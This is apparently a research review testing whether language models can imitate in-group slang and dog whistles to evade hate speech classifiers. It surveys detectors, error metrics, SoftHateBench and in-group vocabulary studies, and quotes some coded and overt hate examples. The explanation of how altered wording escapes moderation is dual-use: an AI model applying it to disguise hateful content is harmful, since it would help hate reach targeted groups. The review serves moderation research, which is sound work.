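# Machine-written in-group slang and the robustness of hate speech classifiers

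## In-group language, hate speech classifiers and the claim under test

Most readers of English take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, but a small antisemitic audience takes it to mean Jewish. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) opens with a 2019 passage in which the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite" and declared it time to end "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would take Hawley to be criticising people who travel a lot and feel little attachment to home, while others heard an attack on Jews. The words alone do not settle what Hawley meant, and expressions of this sort depend on that ambiguity, because an accused speaker can always fall back on the ordinary meaning.

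In-group language, which includes slang, consists of words and usages that mark a writer as a member of a group and that outsiders often misread. Trades, fandoms and circles of friends all have some. Online platforms rely on software for much of their moderation, including hate speech classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether a text is hateful. Classifiers can check far more posts than human staff could, but they can misread in-group language just as human outsiders do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a further concern because they can imitate a way of writing on request. The claim under test is that a language model can imitate the vocabulary of a closed, hateful group, and that the resulting text evades classifiers for hate speech and extremism.

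### Four kinds of in-group language

Two questions help sort the kinds of in-group language in this debate: who the writer wants to understand the words, and who the writer wants to keep out.

A cryptolect is a group's specialised vocabulary, largely opaque to everyone else. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) write in *IYKYK* that extremist groups develop such vocabularies "to exclude or mislead outsiders". Scholars have for years documented the English vocabulary of incels ("involuntary celibates"), an online community of men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues (2021), in *The incel lexicon*, collected about 3.6 million comments from three incel forums on the discussion site Reddit and about 2.1 million random comments from the rest of the site. They ranked every word by frequency in each collection and looked for the words whose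 ranks differed most, using a weighting that kept very common words such as "the" from dominating the result. The method's main advantage is that it needs no initial list of suspicious words, since an outsider could list only words that outsiders already know. The group's terms included "Chad", for a brutish man whom women find attractive, and "Stacy", for Chad's female counterpart. Such vocabularies also spread to outsiders, and by the time of the study a cartoon contrasting Chad with the "virgin" was already in use well beyond the forums as a joke format for comparing any two things.

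A dog whistle is an ordinary expression that carries a second, often hostile, meaning for a narrow audience. Mendelsohn and colleagues explain how it works using an account by the linguists Henderson and McCready, in which a speaker conveys both the content of a sentence and a persona, meaning the kind of person the speaker is. In-group listeners pick up both and combine them to reach the coded meaning. Everyone else picks up only the content, takes it literally and doesn't notice that they have missed anything. Some dog whistles only signal the persona, while others, such as "cosmopolitan", also change the meaning of the sentence.

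Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary lists 340 English dog whistles with more than 1,000 surface forms (the words and spellings of a text, as opposed to what it conveys). A dog whistle can stop working once it is exposed. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on furlough from prison. Critics soon publicly called the advertisement racist, and after that the name no longer worked as a dog whistle, because the people who were not supposed to notice its meaning had learned it.

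Algospeak is wording that writers alter so that people still understand it but automated moderation does not. TikTok creators, for example, have written "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they expected the platform's filters to restrict harmless videos on the subject. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, define algospeak by its explicit intention to avoid machine readability. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, add that its writers want the broadest possible audience and are not trying to build a hidden community.

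A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostility. "Queer" is a familiar English example. The second question has an odd answer here, because the speakers usually have nothing to hide. Custom limits who may say the word, but outsiders can understand it well enough. Classifiers still handle such words poorly, and how much weight to give their mistakes is in dispute.

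| Kind | Whom the writer wants to understand | Whom the writer wants to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptolect | Members of the group | Outsiders in general |
| Dog whistle | Everyone, on the literal level; a narrow audience, on the coded level | The general public, from the coded meaning only |
| Algospeak | As many people as possible | Automated moderation |
| Reclaimed slur | Fellow members, and often anyone | Usually nobody |

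Some real expressions fit more than one row. White supremacists on the message board 4chan once agreed on a set of ordinary words to stand in for slurs. Those words had a second meaning for a narrow audience, as dog whistles do, and were meant to get past moderation software, as algospeak is. But the rows differ enough that we can learn little about the others from a test on one kind. For example, a program that undoes odd spellings won't help detect "cosmopolitan", which is spelled normally.

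### Hate speech, toxicity and extremism

None of the four kinds is hateful by definition. Even on a forum devoted to contempt for women, people use the group's vocabulary to talk about ordinary things. De Kock and colleagues reproduce an incel post that most outsiders could not understand, but it advises exercising to improve one's looks and health. A detector that treats the vocabulary itself as hate speech will flag that post.

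Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic. The documentation for OpenAI's moderation service lists these characteristics as race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. It classifies hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment.

Toxicity is a looser idea, popularised by Perspective, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that the instructions for the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments required only one of these two conditions, so a comment could be labelled toxic for rudeness alone.

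Scholars of terrorism have argued for decades over how to define extremism. De Kock and colleagues use the word for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group, and it has the same meaning here.

Toxicity, hate speech and extremist content can easily occur separately. A stream of obscenities at a referee is toxic but attacks no protected group. A courteous essay arguing that a religious minority can never be loyal citizens contains nothing rude, but it is hate speech, of a kind researchers call soft hate. A notice giving the time and place of a violent movement's next meeting may be neither rude nor openly hateful, yet a platform that bans extremist organising would want to know about it. Research has often blurred these distinctions. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they identify the worst practice as using a toxicity score to answer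 a question about hate speech without mentioning the difference. The meaning of a finding that coded hate "evades detection" therefore depends on what the detector was built to detect.

### Four kinds of detector

Detectors differ most in where they get their definition of the offence.

An encoder classifier is a smaller language model that developers train on labelled posts to output a score, such as a probability of hate. The labellers follow a policy, but its text is not used in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. If most of them contain slurs, it can easily learn to flag slurs. Encoder classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and they can be very accurate on material that resembles their training data, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Detoxify,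 the open classifier that researchers use most, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

A commercial moderation service is a classifier that a company runs on its own computers. Customers send in text and receive scores, but have no access to the model itself. The best known is Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. This arrangement complicates research because the company can replace the model without telling anyone. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), who took RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test sentences with Perspective scores attached, and rescored it with a later version of the service. Although the text was unchanged, about 10,000 sentences moved from toxic to non-toxic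 and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Findings about such a service are therefore specific to the time of testing.

A general language model can also classify posts. The moderator puts the policy and the post into the prompt and asks for a verdict. This needs no training examples, and a new policy takes effect as soon as someone has written it. But it takes more computation, because the model must process a long policy with every post, and many models now generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, measured the difference in November 2026. Three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, needed about 5 to 14 times as much computation per item as the team's specialised classifier.

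A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a written safety policy. Older ones come with a built-in list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard 4 applies its own list unless the user overrides it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of posts on the social network Bluesky, replaced that list with Bluesky's rules. More recent guard models expect a policy from the user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a post, reasons about them and outputs a conclusion. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a much smaller model that takes the content and a plain-language question about one safety concern, and outputs a single score. Iris Content Guard, from the company Reflection, has a built-in policy like the older models. Its developers trained 14 harm categories into the model, which outputs 14 scores in one pass and generates no text.

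Being able to supply the policy seems clearly useful for dealing with coded language, since a moderator can write down what a term means to those who use it. Hartmann and colleagues warn, however, that whoever writes the prompt now defines the offence, and that people document their prompts no better than companies documented their models. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone.

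Large platforms can use more than one kind of classifier. For some harms, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only what they flag to a slower, better reasoning model. The design is sensible, but it makes the first stage especially important, because the reasoning model never receives a post that the first stage does not flag.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system flags a post. The score does not measure an amount of hate. Perspective's score, for example, does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised it on a collection that was half toxic, a mixture unlike that of any real forum. Researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels with cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting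 the choice.

Whether coded language helps a post evade a classifier depends on the threshold for flagging posts. At a threshold of 0.7, a system still flags a post if a change of wording lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.75, but misses it if an equal drop lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.65. An average fall in scores is therefore weaker evidence of evasion than a count of the posts that a system missed.

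Four measures describe how well a detector performs once its threshold is set, and all four can be calculated from one example. A forum has 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and the detector flags 60 of the hateful posts and 45 of the harmless ones.

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of truly hateful posts that the system flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
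- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 60 of 105, or about 57%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate: 2 × 0.571 × 0.60 ÷ (0.571 + 0.60), or about 59%.

Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones. If the system flags 80 of the 100 hateful posts and 180 of the 900 harmless ones at the lower threshold, the detection rate rises to 80%, the false positive rate rises to 20%, and F1 falls to 44%.

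F1 also depends on the share of posts that are hateful. At the original threshold, on a bigger forum with 10,000 posts and still only 100 hateful ones, the detection rate stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 5%. But 5% of 9,900 harmless posts is 495 wrong flags, so precision drops to about 11% and F1 to about 18%. A test set in which half the posts are hateful will therefore give a system a higher F1 than it would get on a real platform, where most posts are harmless.

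It is therefore often more useful to compare how much each system catches at a fixed false positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues reported both F1 and this measure on their own benchmark of conversations with AI assistants. On users' requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an F1 of 88.5% and Iris Content Guard 88.8%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris Content Guard 78.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the difference to prompted reasoning models giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so that a stricter threshold removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones. The benchmark and the policy both belong to the makers of Iris Content Guard, and English conversations with a chatbot differ greatly from forum posts. The ranking may therefore not carry over, though the gap between the two measures probably will.

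Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a detector that measures the wrong thing. Gervais and colleagues (2025), whose work Hartmann and colleagues summarise, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

### Which commercial services still run

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, less than a month from now, and will not directly help users move to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Much of the research on coded hate, including the work of Mendelsohn and colleagues, used Perspective as its detector. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat those experiments or try the same service on new text. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use for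 comparison, but only on those snippets.

The main alternatives are still available. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that customers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety uses a different kind of scale. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes severity levels from 0 to 7, which rate how serious it would be to show the content to someone. In the hate category, prejudiced generalisations about a group are at level 3 and appeals for action against one are at level 6. Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation* lists an older product with a similar name, Azure Content Moderator, as deprecated since February 2024 and due for retirement by February 2027. Older studies that tested "Azure"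 may have used either product, so it is worth checking which one.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, still offers toxicity detection in Comprehend, its text analysis service. AWS's *DetectToxicContent* documents the detector under a prominent notice about features closing to new customers, which is easy to misread as applying to the detector itself. The notice covers topic modelling, event detection and a classifier for unsafe prompts, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* confirms that the other features, including toxicity detection, will continue. The detector is still built to identify toxicity, which is a loose term.

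### The claim as four premises

Style conditioning means steering a language model towards a way of writing, and it has four forms. The user can give instructions that describe the style, or include sample texts in the prompt. A program can use retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant ones along with its task. A developer can also train the model further on text in the style. Moderators can use the same techniques, including domain adaptation, which means training a detector further on text from the community it will have to judge.

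People already write coded hate without language models. If the claim is right, a model would increase the volume and let outsiders write like insiders. The claim rests on four premises, which must all be true of the same texts and the same detectors, because a message that passes every filter is useless to its author if its readers can't understand it.

1. *Classifiers depend on surface form.* Detectors respond to the words and spellings of a post more than to what it conveys, so that hostility in unfamiliar or innocent words gets a low score. The way encoder classifiers learn makes this plausible, and there is direct evidence for one service, since Perspective in 2023 rated hateful sentences as far less toxic after Mendelsohn and colleagues had replaced the names of groups with dog whistles. Whether it is also true of general language models and guard models, which can work from a written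 policy, is a separate matter.

2. *Language models can write in-group language convincingly.* The test of "convincingly" has to be the judgement of members, or of experts who know the group well. A text with a few borrowed words scattered through it would not pass. There are two reasons for doubt at the outset. Developers train their models to refuse hateful requests, and they commonly strip toxic text out of the training data, which, as de Kock and colleagues note, could leave a model with a weak grasp of extremist vocabulary.

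3. *The result stays clear to its audience while classifiers miss it.* Both halves need measuring on the same texts. How hard this is depends on the kind of language. Readers of a cryptolect already know the vocabulary, and there are few of them. Algospeak has to work on strangers, who may stop understanding at about the point where the software does.

4. *Defences that judge meaning do not close the gap.* Such defences include guard models with a policy that explains the group's terms, detectors that can look those terms up, and domain adaptation. A defence could fail here by missing the coded hate. It could also catch the hate by flagging everything that sounds like the group, exercise advice included, so a detection rate in this area means little unless a false positive rate comes with it.

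## Why classifiers miss hostility that avoids hostile words

An encoder classifier infers its rule from labelled posts, so it also learns the peculiarities of the collection. Most collections share a bias towards posts that contain suspicious words. Hateful posts are rare on ordinary platforms, and labelling posts at random would mean reading many harmless ones to find each hateful one, so researchers have often searched for suspicious words and labelled the results. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared ten existing collections. In the two largest from Twitter, only 26% and 30% of the posts were free of slurs and swearing.

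Group names are just as unevenly distributed. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people occur in toxic posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a collection from Twitter and the social network Gab, where 85% of the sentences that used a neutral name for a marginalised group carried a hate label.

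A rule that flagged every mention of Jewish people would therefore be right more than nine times in ten on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the labelled posts, and such a rule removes many errors while adding few. On a synagogue's discussion board, the same rule would flag much of the conversation, nearly always wrongly. It would flag nothing on a forum where antisemites write "cosmopolitan" instead of naming Jewish people. A real classifier weighs thousands of cues like this one and so fails less completely, but it still flags harmless posts and misses hostile ones because it relies on cues that predicted the labels in its training posts.

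Some shortcuts have nothing to do with hate. In one widely used dataset, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising one person's writing habits. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews research on such shortcuts and links them to the sharp drop in performance that detectors with excellent scores on one dataset often show on another.

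Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that misses and false alarms both come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does. They point to results from HateCheck, a 2021 suite of short test sentences. The four models in the original HateCheck study handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but classed most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Training data contain plenty of innocent swearing, because people swear for emphasis all the time, but few examples of slurs used in solidarity.

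The evidence that both errors affect the same people is weaker. Sabadin and colleagues concede that most of it comes from different populations. They tested five open systems in eleven languages and found one system that both flagged too much and missed too much in the same language.

### Early tests

ToxiGen was an attempt to break the link between group names and hate labels. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be hateful and half harmless, and 98% contained no slurs or swearing. They then tested two existing encoder classifiers on a subset that people had checked, and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful statement scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Both classifiers scored 0.57, where chance is 0.5. After further training on ToxiGen, they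 scored 0.96 and 0.93.

The gains were much smaller on three collections of human writing. HateBERT, the classifier that improved more, went from scores of 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. A good part of the larger gains probably came from familiarity with the way GPT-3 writes.

The labels are also open to some doubt. In a side comparison, annotators confirmed only 68% of the supposedly hateful statements that GPT-3 had written without further steering, and 40% of those that Hartvigsen and colleagues had designed to be hard for a classifier. A classifier that labeled the rest as not hateful was correct. Every later benchmark of machine-written subtle hate has the same problem.

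Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled in the group with standard names, slurs or dog whistles, producing 7,665 sentences. Perspective gave the sentences lower scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attacks when they used dog whistles. Surprisingly, it also rated slurs, especially antisemitic ones, lower on average than standard names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that Perspective did not identify some slurs as references to a group, as one would expect of a system that relies on words common in its training data.

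One limit of their test is that they compared average scores and did not count how many sentences fell below a threshold. Another is that a sentence expressing contempt for "cosmopolitans", without context, could be meant literally. Many human readers would take it that way, so a lower score is not always a mistake.

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied algospeak in Chinese in *ToxiCloakCN*. They took 4,582 sentences, about half of them offensive, and made two altered versions, one that replaced characters with others that sound alike and one that used emoji. A plain list of offensive words caught almost nothing in the sound-alike version. For the other detectors they reported macro F1, the average of the F1 for offensive sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. An encoder classifier scored 0.625 on the original sentences, 0.582 on the sound-alikes and 0.615 on the emoji version. OpenAI's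 GPT-4o, with instructions in Chinese, scored 0.796, 0.727 and 0.754. Its score fell more than the encoder's, but it still did better on the altered sentences than the encoder did on the originals.

### Commercial services and newer language models

Companies that sell moderation have more data than academics and more reason to fix these faults. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service and Azure Content Moderator, the older of Microsoft's two products. The test data had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

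Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a collection of long, explicit comments, but 75% of those in ToxiGen. Amazon missed 8% and 52%. Perspective's high miss rate on ToxiGen was partly due to its threshold. Its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements.

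Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to find which words drove the errors. The method masks words in many combinations and measures how the score changes. Neutral names such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms. In ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Two of the team also read a sample of the errors by hand. In 8 to 15% of the misses, depending on the service, the writer had used another expression in place of the group's name. The two readers judged that 7 to 12% of the supposed misses contained no hate, so the labels in the older datasets are imperfect too.

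Current language models do far better on overt hate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful items a model flags and the share of harmless items it passes.

Some models' verdicts still depend on which group a sentence names. Wang and Song took 421 templates that are identical for seven groups except for the group name, and checked whether the verdict changed with the name. For hateful templates, it changed in 10.5% of cases with Hy4 Preview and in 0.9% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 Preview was the worst at recognising hostility towards women, which it missed 8.3 percentage points more often than hostility in the same sentences about other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where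 this happened, the model explained the sentence about women as personal dislike, or denied that it targeted a group, but recognised an attack on a protected group when the sentence named another group. The gap remained when Wang and Song gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

Still, these gaps are small and overall performance is strong. But HateCheck consists mostly of short sentences whose hostility is obvious, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a classifier can detect hostility that a reader has to infer.

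### SoftHateBench

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, January 2026) is a test for soft hate, which sounds like a reasonable argument. It covers 28 target groups and has four tiers of 4,745 items each (18,980 in total). The tiers express the same hostile views in progressively less obvious ways.

- **Overt hate.** These are real posts from six older collections, with insults, threats or thinly veiled contempt. In one of them the writer talks of setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The tier provides a baseline.
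- **Argument.** The text pairs a widely accepted value or generalisation with a claim about a named group, and leaves the hostile conclusion to the reader. The counterpart of the headscarf post observes that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that several have rejected the headscarves of Muslim women. This tier tests whether a detector can follow an argument to where it leads.
- **Vague group.** The argument is the same, but the text only hints at the group. The tier tests how far a detector depends on the name.
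- **Vague hostility.** The view appears in a casual post that disclaims prejudice and never names the group. The tier tests whether a detector can recognise hostility under a friendly tone.

Su and colleagues tested 12 detectors. The three encoder classifiers were HateRoBERTa and two separate models both named HateBERT. The six general language models were GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The three guard models were ShieldGemma 2B, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 4B. All date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. The table gives mean detection rates in per cent.

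| Detectors | Overt hate | Argument | Vague group | Vague hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifiers (3) | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| General language models (6) | 89.8 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Guard models (3) | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

The encoder classifiers caught few of the soft items, which avoid hostile words. HateRoBERTa caught 69% of the overt posts but 12% of the arguments, even though the arguments name the group. One of the two HateBERTs caught none of the soft items, but it caught only a quarter of the overt ones, so its failure has little to do with subtlety.

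The general language models did much better on every tier. Removing the group's name lowered their scores by about 20 points, but some of that drop is excusable because people could not always identify the target either. In a checked sample, annotators could identify it in 99.8% of the arguments but in only 76% of the vague-group items.

The guard models fell between the other two kinds, but their results differed widely. Llama Guard 3 caught 0.6% of the vague-hostility items, and Qwen3Guard caught 42%. Qwen3Guard flagged 28% of the arguments but 71% of the same arguments when the group was left vague, a higher rate than on overt hate. Su and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to coded references. The model may equally have been responding to the roundabout phrasing, whatever the text was about. Only a test on harmless texts with similar phrasing could distinguish the two explanations.

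Some of the general language models' advantage over the guard models may come from their broader instructions. Su and colleagues gave the general models a prompt that told them to flag, among other things, advocacy of exclusion or of removing rights. The guard models received only the text and applied whatever policy their developers had trained into them.

### How many of the misses were mistakes

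A miss counts as an error only if the text was hateful. Su and colleagues had three trained annotators judge whether a reader could infer a hostile view from each of the three soft versions of 500 cases. At least two annotators said yes for 85% of the arguments, 76% of the vague-group items and 64% of the vague-hostility items. Judging by these annotations, more than a third of the vague-hostility items, the hardest tier, may not be hateful.

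That weakens the headline figure, but a simple calculation shows by how much at most. Take 100 items from the vague-hostility tier. The average detector misses 78.8 of them, and annotators would confirm 64 and not the other 36. The assumption kindest to the detector is that it passed all 36 unconfirmed items, rightly, and that these account for 36 of its misses. That still leaves 42.8 misses among the 64 confirmed items:

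(78.8 − 36) / 64 ≈ 67%

The 64% is a sample estimate, and over its 95% interval the bound runs from about 64% to 69%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of at least 49% for the arguments, 57% for the vague-group items, and 89% for the encoder classifiers on the hardest tier. The finding that the average detector misses most of this material therefore holds even under the worst-case assumption about the annotators' doubts.

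The annotators' doubts leave a much wider range of possible miss rates for the best detector, GPT-5-mini, which missed 50.2% of the vague-hostility items. If it passed all of the 36% of items that the annotators did not confirm, it missed (50.2 − 36) / 64, or about 22%, of the confirmed ones. If it flagged all the unconfirmed items, it missed 50.2 / 64, or about 78%, of the confirmed ones. The published results don't show where in this range the actual rate falls. Su and colleagues could narrow the range by matching the annotators' verdicts on each item with each detector's output.

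Whether a missed text counts as an error depends on which rules the detector was supposed to enforce. Su and colleagues describe soft hate as policy-compliant because it avoids explicit violations such as slurs and threats. A guard model that passes such a text under a policy against slurs and threats has applied the policy correctly. Some targets also fall outside most definitions of hate speech. GPT-5-mini caught 85% of the arguments against gay and lesbian people and 20% of those against "the elite", but few platforms would call the lower rate a failure.

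Su and colleagues say that the main test has no harmless items. A detector that flagged everything would therefore have scored 100% on every tier. Gemma 3 4B caught 73.5% of the arguments, while the larger GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, caught 48.9%. Su and colleagues read this as a sign that general reasoning is not enough, but Gemma may just flag more of everything, which the main test cannot rule out.

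A small appendix test of three of the models mixes soft hate with harmless texts that argue the opposite, for example that a group deserves welcome or protection. GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 72.6% and a macro F1 of 71.1% on this test, compared with 95.1% and 92.3% on HateCheck. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 62.3% and 56.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B had 55.1% and 44.1%.

If half of the items were harmless, these pairs of numbers are enough to work out the two error rates:

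- GPT-5-mini caught about 50% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 caught about 25% and wrongly flagged almost none.
- GPT-OSS-20B caught about 11% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1%.

The three detection rates match the models' results on the vague-hostility tier, so the assumption is probably right. The models were therefore cautious, and GPT-5-mini's lead did not come from flagging texts at random. But the harmless texts were kind remarks about minorities, which are easy to classify. The false positive rate on harder texts, such as angry but legitimate complaints about immigration policy, remains unknown.

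The way the items were selected also widened the gap between the overt tier and the rest. To confirm that the overt posts were hateful, Su and colleagues ran 35,084 posts that people had already labelled as hate through 11 detectors and kept only those that more than seven flagged, which was fewer than half. At least five of those 11 detectors, and probably six, were later among the 12 under test. The 76.8% on overt hate therefore comes from posts that detectors like these easily catch, and the tested detectors would catch less of the overt hate on a real platform. For the soft items, Su and colleagues instead left out texts that two other hate classifiers flagged, so encoder classifiers that resemble those two were bound to do badly.

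The generated texts are still realistic. Su and colleagues mixed 155 of them with 155 real examples of soft hate from X, and annotators told the two apart correctly 57% of the time, not far above chance. But the drop from 76.8 to 21.2 is a difference between two selected sets, and the difference in real-world text is probably smaller.

### The unstated premise

To find out why the models fail, Su and colleagues also tested whether they could detect this kind of hostility once the implied step was stated. They reran three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, adding either the premise, meaning the intermediate conclusion the reader is supposed to draw, or the premise and the general rule that leads from it to the hostile view. Detection rates rose for every model on every soft tier. The largest jump they report was on the vague-hostility tier, where Qwen3 4B went from 23.0%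 to 92.4% with the premise and to 94.2% with the rule as well.

They conclude that the models can recognise hate speech well enough but fail because they miss steps in the reasoning. But in the worked example, the added premise is itself an accusation against a whole group, which a model can flag without following any argument. The visible text says that groups which increase crime harm the community, and that a particular group increases crime in the town. The added premise is that this group harms the community. On the vague-hostility tier, a premise of this form helps even more, because it names the group and the post does not. The rule added less than two points, as one would expect if the premise were already enough for the model to flag the post.

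So the experiment may show only that small models can recognise explicit hostility, and these three had already caught 93 to 97% of the overt posts. Su and colleagues don't report two controls that would help. One is to give the models the premise without the post. If detection stays near 92%, the post contributed nothing. The other is to attach premises to harmless posts on the same subjects and count the false alarms.

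Their explanation could still be correct. GPT-5-mini caught 70% of the arguments with no help, so at least one model often infers the conclusion. But nobody supplies the premise to a moderation system in use. Methods that add missing context must identify what a post implies without attributing the same accusation to every post that mentions a minority and crime.

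## How well language models read in-group language

To work out what a coded post implies, a model must identify which words belong to a group's language, define them as the group uses them, and judge whether a particular use is hostile. A model fails at the first step if it treats "Chad" as a man's first name, and at the second if it identifies the word as incel slang but defines it as a lonely man. Even a model that defines every word correctly can misjudge a post, because incels use the same words to attack women and to swap exercise tips.

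Researchers have tested spotting and defining far more often than judging.

### Spotting and defining words from two extremist forums

De Kock and colleagues presented the largest test at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They collected 19.4 million public posts, up to November 2024, from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum with posts going back to 2001, and Incels, a forum that opened in 2017. They tested seven open language models, the newest being Llama 3.3 70B from December 2024.

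From each forum, a program first picked 3,050 words whose pattern of use suggested they mattered to the group. Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these communities then read ten examples of each word and judged whether seeing it in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think the writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. Only one expert judged each list, but in a trial on 50 words the experts agreed well with one of the paper's authors.

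In the spotting test, each model classified words as in-group language or not. Llama 3.3 70B did best on both forums, with an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Detailed instructions, which named the forum and its ideology and described what counts as in-group language, raised its F1 by about ten points on each forum.

The gap between the forums is weak evidence of which vocabulary is harder to spot, because F1 depends on the share of positive items. In-group language makes up 46% of the words on the Incels list, so a program that labeled every word as in-group would score 63%. On the Stormfront list, where the share is 13%, the same program would score 23%. Llama 3.3 beat this baseline by 17 points on Incels and 41 on Stormfront.

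Users of incel slang keep building new words from the same few parts, such as "chad" and the "-cel" of "incel", which makes their vocabulary easier to spot. Of the 1,401 accepted words, 570 contain one of seven such parts. A model that recognises a few of these words can identify an unfamiliar one from its spelling alone. Stormfront's language relies more on acronyms and symbols, which don't offer this clue.

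When de Kock and colleagues left out the 570 words, the best F1 on Incels fell from 80.0% to 71.0%. Some of that drop comes from removing only positive items, which lowers F1 even if the model does just as well on the rest. For example, if Llama 3.3 had a precision and a detection rate of 80% each on the full list and still detected 80% of the remaining words, its F1 would fall to about 75%.

Familiar word parts helped the models much less with meaning. The models did not define words with familiar parts much more accurately than other words, and they sometimes explained words ending in "-cel" as having to do with excelling.

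In a variant of the spotting test, de Kock and colleagues had the models list the in-group words in a whole post, then scored the verdict on one target word per post. The F1 scores were similar to those for single words, but the two versions gave the same verdict in only 71% of cases for Incels and 79% for Stormfront. In the remaining cases, the answer depended on how the question was asked.

For the defining test, Llama 3.3 70B defined 300 words from each forum under four conditions, and the experts graded the definitions. When the model was given only the word and a note that it was in-group language, 44.7% of its definitions of Incels words were correct. When it was given the forum's name, a description of the task and ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were correct. The posts improved the results substantially over the instructions alone, but they don't account for the whole gain, because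 the model was also told which forum the word came from.

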